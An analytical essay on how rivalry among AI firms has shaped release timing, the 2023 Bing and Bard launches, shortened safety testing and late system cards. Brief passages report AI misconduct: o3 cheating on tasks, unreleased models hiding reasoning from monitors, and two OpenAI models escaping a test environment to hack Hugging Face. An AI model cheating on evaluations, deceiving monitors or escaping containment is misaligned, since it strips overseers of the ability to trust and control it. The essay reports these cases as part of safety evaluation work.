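Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, when it came out on 18 November 2025. By 23 April 2026, five more models had taken the lead in turn: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each leader lasted 31 days on average before another model overtook it. In two of these five changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The website Globaia, using the same index, counts only 12 changes of leading firm since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

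Many of these changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by less than one point, while the margin of error on each score is about 10 points wide. In March 2026 the top four firms on LMArena's ranking were within 22 points of each other, according to Stanford HAI (2026). In this rating system, a 22-point lead means voters would prefer the first firm's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. Quick turnover at the top is therefore better evidence that the leaders are close together than that they are rushing. The two may be connected, since in several of the economic models, firms push hardest when they are nearly level.

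Which releases an analyst includes can change conclusions about progress as well as pace. To study whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI runs its analysis once with only record-setting models and again with every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### A test for counter-launches

A counter-launch is a release or announcement that a firm times in response to a rival's. Firms that often do this should have more launches close to a rival's than they would by chance, so the first step is to work out how many to expect by chance.

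Suppose a firm's rivals make 20 major releases a year on random days. The chance that at least one of them falls on the same day as a given launch, the day before or the day after is

1 − (362/365)²⁰ ≈ 15%.

About 4 of 29 launches would then fall within a day of a rival's, even if no firm paid attention to any other.

The calendar by Borri and colleagues contains 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI from April 2024 to March 2026. It suits this test because they compiled it to study share prices and had no reason to favour launches that coincided. A typical firm's rivals on the list made about 12 releases a year, so about 2.7 of the 29 releases would be expected by chance to fall within a day of a rival's. Two did, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 14 May. The list therefore gives no sign that firms often timed releases to counter a rival's.

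The result could depend on the period or the list of releases used. A second list, from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), covers 47 releases by eight firms from November 2022 to August 2025. A third covers 20 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between August 2025 and May 2026, including smaller models, with dates from Epoch AI.

| Releases | Window | Close to a rival's | Expected by luck |
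|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues (29) | 1 day | 2 | 2.7 |
| Borri and colleagues (29) | 3 days | 4 | 6.0 |
| Borri and colleagues (29) | 7 days | 10 | 11.3 |
| The same list plus GPT-5.3 Codex (30) | 1 day | 4 | 2.9 |
| Björkegren (47) | 1 day | 4 | 5.5 |
| Epoch AI's dates (20) | 1 day | 4 | 2.5 |

Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to the first list raises the number of same-day pairs from one to two, because it came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6. But adding a model because its date matches another's biases the test. The list of 20 launches based on Epoch AI's dates has less of this bias and still contains two same-day pairs: the pair above, and Claude Opus 4.1 with OpenAI's gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Chance alone would produce at least two pairs about 40% of the time in either the expanded first list or the Epoch AI list.

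The two calendars also differ on which launches coincided. Björkegren's leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash, so it shows no rival launch close to GPT-4o's. Its two coinciding pairs are GPT-4 with the first Claude, on 14 March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 with Meta's Llama 3.3, on 5 and 6 December 2024. Borri and colleagues list the September 2024 preview of o1 instead of the full version. Some dates differ by a day between sources, which could matter in a one-day test but doesn't change any of these counts.

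Assuming that launches fall on random days makes the expected numbers slightly too low. All but one of the 29 launches fell on a weekday, and allowing for this raises the expected number from 2.7 to about 3.3. Releases also became more frequent over the period, which makes coincidences more likely towards the end.

This test could easily miss two or three deliberate counter-launches, because the 29 releases would need to include about five close pairs before luck became an unlikely explanation. Its one-day window would also miss a firm that answers a rival three weeks later. The results are evidence against the idea that the leading companies routinely time their launches to coincide, but they cannot show whether any particular launch was a response to a rival.

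### Launches that seemed to answer a rival

Some of the well-known cases from 2024 to 2026 provide much stronger evidence than others that a firm changed its plans because of a rival.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date weeks earlier, so OpenAI could have known that it would be first by a day. That makes coincidence less likely than the dates alone suggest. But OpenAI has not said that it chose the date for this reason, and a company may time a launch to avoid following a rival's big event without having rushed its product.

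Four firms released models within 25 days in November and December 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This cluster is weak evidence of rivalry by itself. The calendar by Borri and colleagues has five releases in the 30 days up to 11 December, and if its 29 dates were random, there would be a roughly 40% chance of a cluster at least that dense somewhere in the two years it covers.

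The evidence from inside OpenAI is stronger. The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that at the start of December its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects such as advertising. The Verge then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December in response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, said at the launch that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date, because the model had been in development for months.

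These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 from scratch in the 23 days after Gemini 3, but it could have changed how it spent the last few weeks of development and when it ended them. The memo is good evidence that rivalry changed the company's priorities. The evidence that rivalry also changed the launch date is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources whom a senior executive contradicted.

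**Anthropic and OpenAI, February 2026.** Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February, with almost identical scores on Epoch AI's index (155.3 and 155.9). Neither firm could have developed its model in response to the other's launch. The dates alone don't show whether one firm learned of the other's plans and moved its own date by a few days, or both were ready at about the same time.

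*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) describes a wave of releases by Chinese firms around the Lunar New Year in February 2026 as part of a pattern that began with DeepSeek's success a year earlier, but it does not test whether the wave was more than chance. According to the calendar by Borri and colleagues, MiniMax and Zhipu released models on 12 February, ByteDance on 14 February and Alibaba on 16 February, the day before the holiday. The holiday gave each firm a reason to finish by then, whatever its rivals were doing. The firms may also have been competing for users who had time to try new apps during the holiday.

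The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook it on a leading index a few days later. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) notes speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve to answer rivals. The sequence fits that theory, but Taboga found no public evidence confirming it. If the theory were true, a quick response would not necessarily be rushed, because the firm could have tested the model while holding it back.

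Of these cases, only the 2023 Bing and Bard launches and the code red have evidence from inside a company that a rival's product changed its plans.

### Whether a launch takes customers from rivals

Firms have a stronger incentive to launch before a rival if launches take customers from other firms than if they mainly bring new people into the market.

*New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland Smith School of Business, 2026) describes research by Daniel McCarthy and three colleagues on worldwide use of mobile AI apps from May 2023 to December 2025. Every major model launch they tracked coincided with growth across the whole market, and they found little evidence that one firm gained at another's expense. ChatGPT had about 79% of the market, Gemini 12% and Claude under 1%, though Claude earned over 40 times as much per user as Gemini.

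McCarthy adds an example from February 2026, when millions of people moved to Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's user numbers stayed roughly flat while Anthropic's rose sharply. McCarthy takes this as a sign that the episode drew new people to AI assistants. But in a fast-growing market, a firm with flat user numbers is losing market share, and OpenAI might have grown without the protest.

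The main finding has a similar weakness. The use of AI apps grew throughout the period, so almost any set of dates would coincide with growth. Showing that launches expanded the market would require evidence of faster growth after launches than at other times, and showing whether they hurt rivals would require comparing each rival's growth with what it would have been without the launch. The study also covers only mobile apps, while much of the competition is for businesses and programmers.

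OpenRouter is a service through which developers can use models from many companies. Taboga estimates that weekly use there of the closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share of all use fell from 64% to 23%. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of OpenRouter accounts use at least two providers, and that only 6% to 13% of accounts that try one of five leading providers for the first time are still active with it in the twelfth week. These customers probably switch more than most, since the service exists to make switching easy. A late launch could lose a firm such customers even in a growing market, although the same ease of switching would let it win them back.

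McCarthy and colleagues expect the present coexistence between firms to weaken as growth slows and money becomes harder to raise. If they are right, firms would have more incentive to launch first.

### Other reasons for faster releases

Segreto argues that no company can slow down without losing business customers within a quarter. Segreto gives no data for this, and at least four other explanations also fit the release dates.

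**Smaller updates.** Companies used to save improvements for an occasional flagship, and now they release them as they go. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index fit this account. They rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is not a clear difference given the margins of error. But OpenAI spread the second gain over five releases in eight and a half months, one of which scored no higher than the model before it. Segreto notes that a company can make this change only once, so it cannot keep shortening the gaps between releases.

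Progress has also sped up, so smaller updates do not fully explain the faster pace of releases. Baciak and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards.

**AI-assisted development.** SwiftAlerts made its count to check a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, that companies able to use their own AI to build the next model should release models faster and faster. The pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI fits, but SwiftAlerts points out that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern. The timing also limits how much AI-assisted development can explain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This growth implies that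 they used the agents far less in 2025, when OpenAI's release gap had already halved.

**More computing power.** According to the same page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With more chips, a company can train and test more models at once. But Google has plenty of computing power and its releases did not speed up steadily, so chips alone are not enough for a steady speedup.

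Conferences and holidays cause launches to cluster without making any company faster overall. For example, Amazon announced its Nova 2 models at its own annual conference on 2 December 2025, the same day the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3.

Rivalry could be driving some of these causes. A company may buy more chips or adopt AI tools because it fears a competitor, and both would shorten the time between its releases even if no manager moved a launch date. But Google, Meta and DeepSeek faced the same competitors as OpenAI and Anthropic and did not show the same steady acceleration. Competitive pressure alone cannot explain why only OpenAI and Anthropic sped up steadily, unless it affects firms differently depending on their position, as in some models of patent races.

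## Microsoft and Google's chatbot launches in 2023

Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and Google launched one called Bard. Employees of both companies later told journalists what managers and safety reviewers had said to each other before the launches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's leaders declare a "code red" |
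| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard but opens it only to testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches the new Bing as a limited preview |
| 8 February | Alphabet, Google's parent company, loses about $100 billion in market value after news of an error in a Bard advertisement |
| 16 February | The New York Times publishes a columnist's disturbing conversation with Bing |
| 17 February | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats |
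| 21 March | Google opens Bard to some of the public |

Most of the evidence from inside Microsoft and Google comes from two news investigations published in April 2023. The New York Times report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. The Bloomberg report, reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on documents and 18 current and former Google workers. Some people may have spoken to both, so the reports may not be fully independent.

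### How ChatGPT changed Google's plans

Google could have released a chatbot years earlier. It announced a similar system, Meena, in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people who knew about the decision. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, even Google's engineers could have trouble accessing its most advanced models.

After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders accepted more risk. Employees said the leaders expected the public to forgive the flaws of new products if Google called them "experiments". Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who review advanced technology that releasing AI was now the company's priority and that they should fast-track it. Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment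 of possible harms. The article also described memos in which Meta employees urged their company to approve AI products faster.

Comparing Google before and after ChatGPT is the closest this history comes to comparing the same firm with and without a rival. But ChatGPT's estimated 100 million monthly users were also evidence that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, so launching one may have looked less dangerous to Google's reputation than it had in 2020. The technology had also improved since Meena. These changes might have led Google to release a chatbot eventually, but they do not explain why Walker told reviewers to hurry, so the evidence that a rival sped up Google's launch is strong.

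The evidence that competition influenced the exact launch dates is weaker. Google announced Bard on 6 February, one day before Microsoft's event, and Mollman (2023) reported that the speed of Microsoft's rollout had caught Google off guard. That would fit a hurried announcement, but neither newspaper investigation explains how Google chose the date.

### The reviewers who opposed Bard

Google scored new products on several measures of readiness, including child safety and "fairness", its term for reducing bias. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible innovation group, told its members that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety still required a score of 100%. For fairness, Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%.

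Google employees who tried Bard before its release reported serious faults. One found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another found that its scuba-diving advice could kill. In February, an employee posted a message asking colleagues not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 people viewed.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking its release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai removed that recommendation from their assessment and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputes part of this account, telling the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that the edits corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Gennai told Bloomberg that senior leaders from product, research and business then approved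 a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

The two sides disagree about whether the edits made Bard look safer than the reviewers believed it was. But Gennai gave a reason for removing the recommendation and did not deny removing it. If the senior leaders saw only the edited document, they may not have known that the people who had examined Bard most closely wanted to stop it.

Google completed a safety review and launched Bard despite the result, so counting completed reviews would not have revealed the problem. Some employees, however, thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

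Rivalry was also only one reason Google's safeguards were weak. The company had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, long before ChatGPT. Two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. In January 2023 the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance, during wider cuts of about 12,000 jobs at Google and Alphabet. The reviewers who objected to Bard therefore already had little power, and the hurry to answer ChatGPT made it easier to overrule them.

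### Microsoft's plans before and after ChatGPT

In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that competitors' progress in AI had left him "very, very worried". Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI that year, and Confino (2024) describes the exchange between Scott and Nadella as the start of the company's investment in AI.

Microsoft began building the new Bing before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the project. Nadella saw OpenAI's newest model in summer 2022, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. Microsoft was already adding OpenAI's models to Bing when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, Business Standard reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would upstage their product, while others thought Bing could learn from how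 the public used it. Microsoft may have hurried the last stage of the work because of ChatGPT, but no evidence that it changed the launch date is as clear as Walker's instruction at Google.

ChatGPT's release had surprised even members of OpenAI's board. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 that the board was extremely concerned about the lack of communication before the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who brought the case against OpenAI. This testimony does not address how OpenAI tested the chatbot.

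The best-known document from Microsoft is an email by Sam Schillace, a technology executive, who wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Schillace sent the email in March 2023, a month after the Bing chatbot launched, although people often cite it to explain that launch. The email is good evidence of how one senior manager thought about speed, but it doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft skipped a particular test for Bing.

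About ten months before the Bard dispute, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the launch not to release an unfinished product, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its responsible AI policies. Three people involved in the work said that ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems.

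Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people did have access to the training data. Microsoft had also linked the chatbot to search results to make its answers more accurate.

Microsoft broke up most of its Ethics and Society team in October 2022 and laid off the remaining members in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so rivalry with it is unlikely to have caused the October breakup. The March layoffs came too late to affect the Bing launch in February.

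### The disputed test in India

The most serious allegation about Microsoft is that it skipped a required approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board to review powerful models before release. In a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo also said the board heard that Bing was acting strangely towards users but did nothing to stop a wider launch.

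Kokotajlo had heard about the missing approval from others. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied the account, saying the tests in India had used no OpenAI models. Shaw added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. A later Windows Central report on Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive repeated the claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations.

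Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", but it did not say who made those models. Microsoft wrote in a policy document that it and OpenAI had set up the board's review process in 2021 and had applied it to GPT-4. It did not say there whether that review came before any test in India.

Nobody disputes that some users in India encountered an erratic chatbot before the worldwide launch. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the bot already had similar problems in November 2022. If Kokotajlo is right, Microsoft skipped a safeguard and then had direct warning of how GPT-4 would behave in Bing. If Shaw is right, the joint board had no OpenAI model to review, and the complaints from India were a weaker warning because they concerned a different model. Either way, the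 test began before Microsoft could have seen the public's response to ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of how that response influenced Microsoft.

### What went wrong after the launches

Google's own advertisement for Bard contained the chatbot's first public mistake, a claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Alphabet's market value then fell by about $100 billion in a day, though investors may also have been reacting to the new Bing, which Microsoft had presented the day before. Alphabet's own shareholders bore the loss, so it was not an externality, and it gave Google a reason to be more careful. A fact-check of the advertisement could have caught the error without a safety review.

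Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors, and users began compiling the chatbot's failures for further study, Fortune (2023) reported. In longer conversations, Bing insulted some users and told the Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft called the new Bing a work in progress and said the first week had helped it improve the product, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*.

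The problem mostly arose in long chats, so ten days after the launch Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day. Five days later it was confident enough to extend Bing to phones, as Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported. Microsoft could act quickly because it ran the chatbot on its own servers and had given only some people access. But limiting chat length needed no new research, so Microsoft could have done it at launch if it had taken the earlier complaints more seriously. The product would probably have been less impressive.

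The harm that followed was mostly embarrassment. Neither newspaper investigation describes anyone who crashed a plane or had a diving accident after taking Bard's advice. One argument for early release, given in The Decoder, is that AI can benefit society only if developers improve it with the public. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager, also welcomed the push OpenAI had given Google.

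The reviewers may have been right about the risk despite the lack of serious injuries, since few people may have asked for dangerous advice and fewer would have followed it. The launches may have done more lasting harm to the companies' ability to check later, more powerful models. Ethics staff at Google said speaking up had become futile. No one has traced a later accident to these weaker safeguards, so their link to serious harm remains unproven.

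### What moving first was worth

Microsoft's share of the search market grew only slightly. StatCounter, which estimates share from the visits that search engines send to websites, put Bing at about 3% worldwide in January 2023 and about 4% in late 2025, while Google fell from about 93% to about 90%. These figures leave out questions that people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, so they understate how much Google's position changed, but most of those questions did not go to Bing. In April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering Bing as the search engine on its devices, which seemed to confirm the value of being first, but it kept Google.

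Microsoft did better as an investor. It had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nadella testified that the investment had worked out well because Microsoft took the risk. The return depends on OpenAI's success, and Microsoft would have owned its stake even if Bing had come out after Bard. The early start also did not secure Microsoft a lead in AI. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes a shareholder suit alleging that the company fell behind other developers while praising its own products.

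OpenAI has the best claim to a first-mover advantage. ChatGPT came out 16 weeks before Bard opened to the public, and it was still far ahead of Gemini, Bard's successor, in the study of mobile AI apps by McCarthy and colleagues. Some of that lead may have come from people preferring the product rather than from its early start. Google still recovered from its late start, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite releasing Claude to the public after ChatGPT.

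Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, reached the public six weeks before Bard. This lead directly tests Schillace's claim that weeks can decide the winner, and most people kept the search engine they already had. Google could probably have given Bard's reviewers another month without losing much of its search business. Its managers could not have known that in March 2023, when ChatGPT was growing faster than they had expected and Microsoft was releasing new AI products every week.

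## Reports of shortened testing and missing safety documents

Since 2024, people who test AI models have complained that companies give them too little time to find out what a model can do. Google's reviewers, by contrast, had time to assess Bard, and the dispute was over what happened to their advice. The testers' accounts are relevant to the second part of the claim about rivalry, that speed displaces safety work.

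### What testers do with the time

Before a release, testers try to learn what a model can do at its best, how people could misuse it and whether it breaks rules on its own. Much of the work is elicitation, the search for instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task with simple supporting software may succeed with better software, so a short test can make it look safer than it is. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, spent about one workday on elicitation for each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, and warned that other software might reveal much greater abilities.

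Companies also ask outside experts to attack a model, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outsiders, who together spoke 45 languages, did this for GPT-4o. Testers also need many repeat runs because some behaviour is rare. METR found OpenAI's o3 model cheating in about 1% of all its task attempts, but in 5 of 24 attempts at one task.

A company needs time to fix the problems testers find. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%.

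### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The Post's three sources, all anonymous, said members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

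A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, confirmed that testing was limited to a single week. The representative thought this was long enough to complete the tests but said, "This (was) just not the best way to do it." The team had prepared for the short schedule. In April it agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. It also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the advisers had limited time to review the results. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

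This is the best-documented case of a launch date cutting into safety work, because both sides agree that the tests were done in one week. It is weaker evidence of danger, since the employees who complained expected the model to pass. That week also covered only one set of tests. Outside red-teaming ran from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it. Some of the later work concerned voice features, and Held said OpenAI had left some multimedia features out of the launch to continue safety work on them.

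Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned within days of the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike spoke openly and from direct experience, but the statement does not mention a skipped test or a competitor. A few days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited sources who said that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it had promised for work on the most dangerous kinds of AI. If they are right, OpenAI put less into long-term safety research than it had planned, but this does not show how long it tests each product. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, was more specific about launches, describing a pattern of "rushed and not very solid"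 safety work done to meet shipping dates.

### From months to days

Nine months after Held's promise of more time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Its eight sources were either OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the story as saying that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change reckless. According to Windows Central, testers of GPT-4 found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A few days of testing would have missed those abilities unless testers' methods had improved a great deal.

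OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models on expert data to see how dangerous a determined person could make them in areas such as biological weapons. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result from such a test for GPT-4o but none for newer models. This complaint is easier to check than one about how many days testing lasted, because it concerns only whether OpenAI ran the test.

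Outside testers were still complaining in July 2026, when some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Suppose a group can make 250 attempts a day and has 50 tasks to test. It can try each task 25 times in five days, or 100 times in 20 days. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts at a task, the group has a 22% chance of seeing this at least once in 25 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

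In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because researchers had struggled to control them even in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Longer testing would help little if a model can deceive its testers. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety in future launches, but Mills does not describe any test that either company had shortened.

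### Published testing times

Companies and outside evaluators sometimes publish how long testing took. The table adds these figures to those from the news reports.

| Model | Release | Testing time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risk | OpenAI's representative |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Early March to late June for outside red-teaming | OpenAI |
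| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR received an early version one week before release | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days for METR's work | OpenAI |
| o3 | April 2025 | "Days" for some testers | Financial Times |

The Decoder reported that METR worked on o3 for three weeks instead of 15 days. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access that OpenAI provided but does not state how long the testing took.

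These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The six months for GPT-4 appear to cover the whole testing effort, while the 15 days for o3 cover the work of one outside group. GPT-4o could count as having had one week of testing or ten weeks before launch. Still, METR thought its time with o3 was short and expected that more elicitation would have produced better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

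A short test does not always mean a company was in a hurry. METR spent about a day each testing DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, so there was no launch deadline to meet. Evaluators' limited staff and money can also keep tests short.

Longer testing can also carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Another month of tests in the same environment would have given the models more chances to escape. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. On this view, testers need to start earlier rather than add days just before a launch.

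### Safety documents that came late or never

Outsiders usually rely on a model's system card to learn how the company tested it. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and followed with a short card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card six weeks later, in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

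Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that developers were making a pattern of launching models well before the promised documents, or without them. Bogen also criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety tests of powerful models. The explanation for GPT-4.1 resembles Google's decision to call Bard an experiment, since in both cases the company's label for its product lowered the standard it had to meet.

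A company that publishes a model card late may still have finished its safety tests before launch. But outsiders then cannot check the work in the weeks when people start to use the model, which is when checking matters most. Competition could explain the delay, because a firm gains time on its rivals by launching before its card is ready. The delay could also happen because the firm puts little value on documentation, with or without competitors. Dated records of each test would at least show whether the safety work was complete at launch.

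A developer can restrict what an outside evaluator reports, even when the report is published promptly. METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on secret information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

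### How the companies answer

#### Automated tests are faster

OpenAI says automation has made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps when a computer can grade the answers, but some results need human judgement. For example, METR tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

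An experiment could settle whether fast tests are good enough. After a company tests a model for a few days, a second team would spend several months testing the same model and record every dangerous ability the first team missed. If the second team rarely found anything important, the companies would be right that they need less time than they did for GPT-4.

#### Testing starts on earlier versions

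Testers often work on checkpoints, versions saved before training ends, and OpenAI maintains that these are nearly identical to the final models. A former technical employee called the practice bad. Testing checkpoints saves time, and it may do no harm if the early version is far from having any dangerous ability. But models can change a lot late in development. The share of correct responses to questions about a speaker's personal traits rose from 60% in an early version of GPT-4o to 84% in the released one. This was an improvement, but a tester who saw only the early version would have had the wrong figure.

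In its o3-mini system card, OpenAI said which tests it had run on earlier versions and which on the final model. This is useful to readers, but it does not show how much the earlier results would change on the final model. Companies could check this by repeating a random sample of the early tests on the final model and publishing both sets of results.

#### Some updates are too small to need full tests

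OpenAI gave this kind of reply about GPT-4.1. It is reasonable for a single minor update, but small gains add up. If a company runs its full tests only when a model scores at least 5 points higher than its predecessor, five updates of 2 points each would raise the score by 10 points without a full test. To avoid this, a company could compare each update with the last model it fully tested and decide in advance how large a gain requires another full test.

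#### Companies have delayed launches

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed its Astra model in August 2026 because it feared that hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier AI company had publicly slowed a model over cybersecurity. News that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue came the same month, so competition does not always prevent a delay. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

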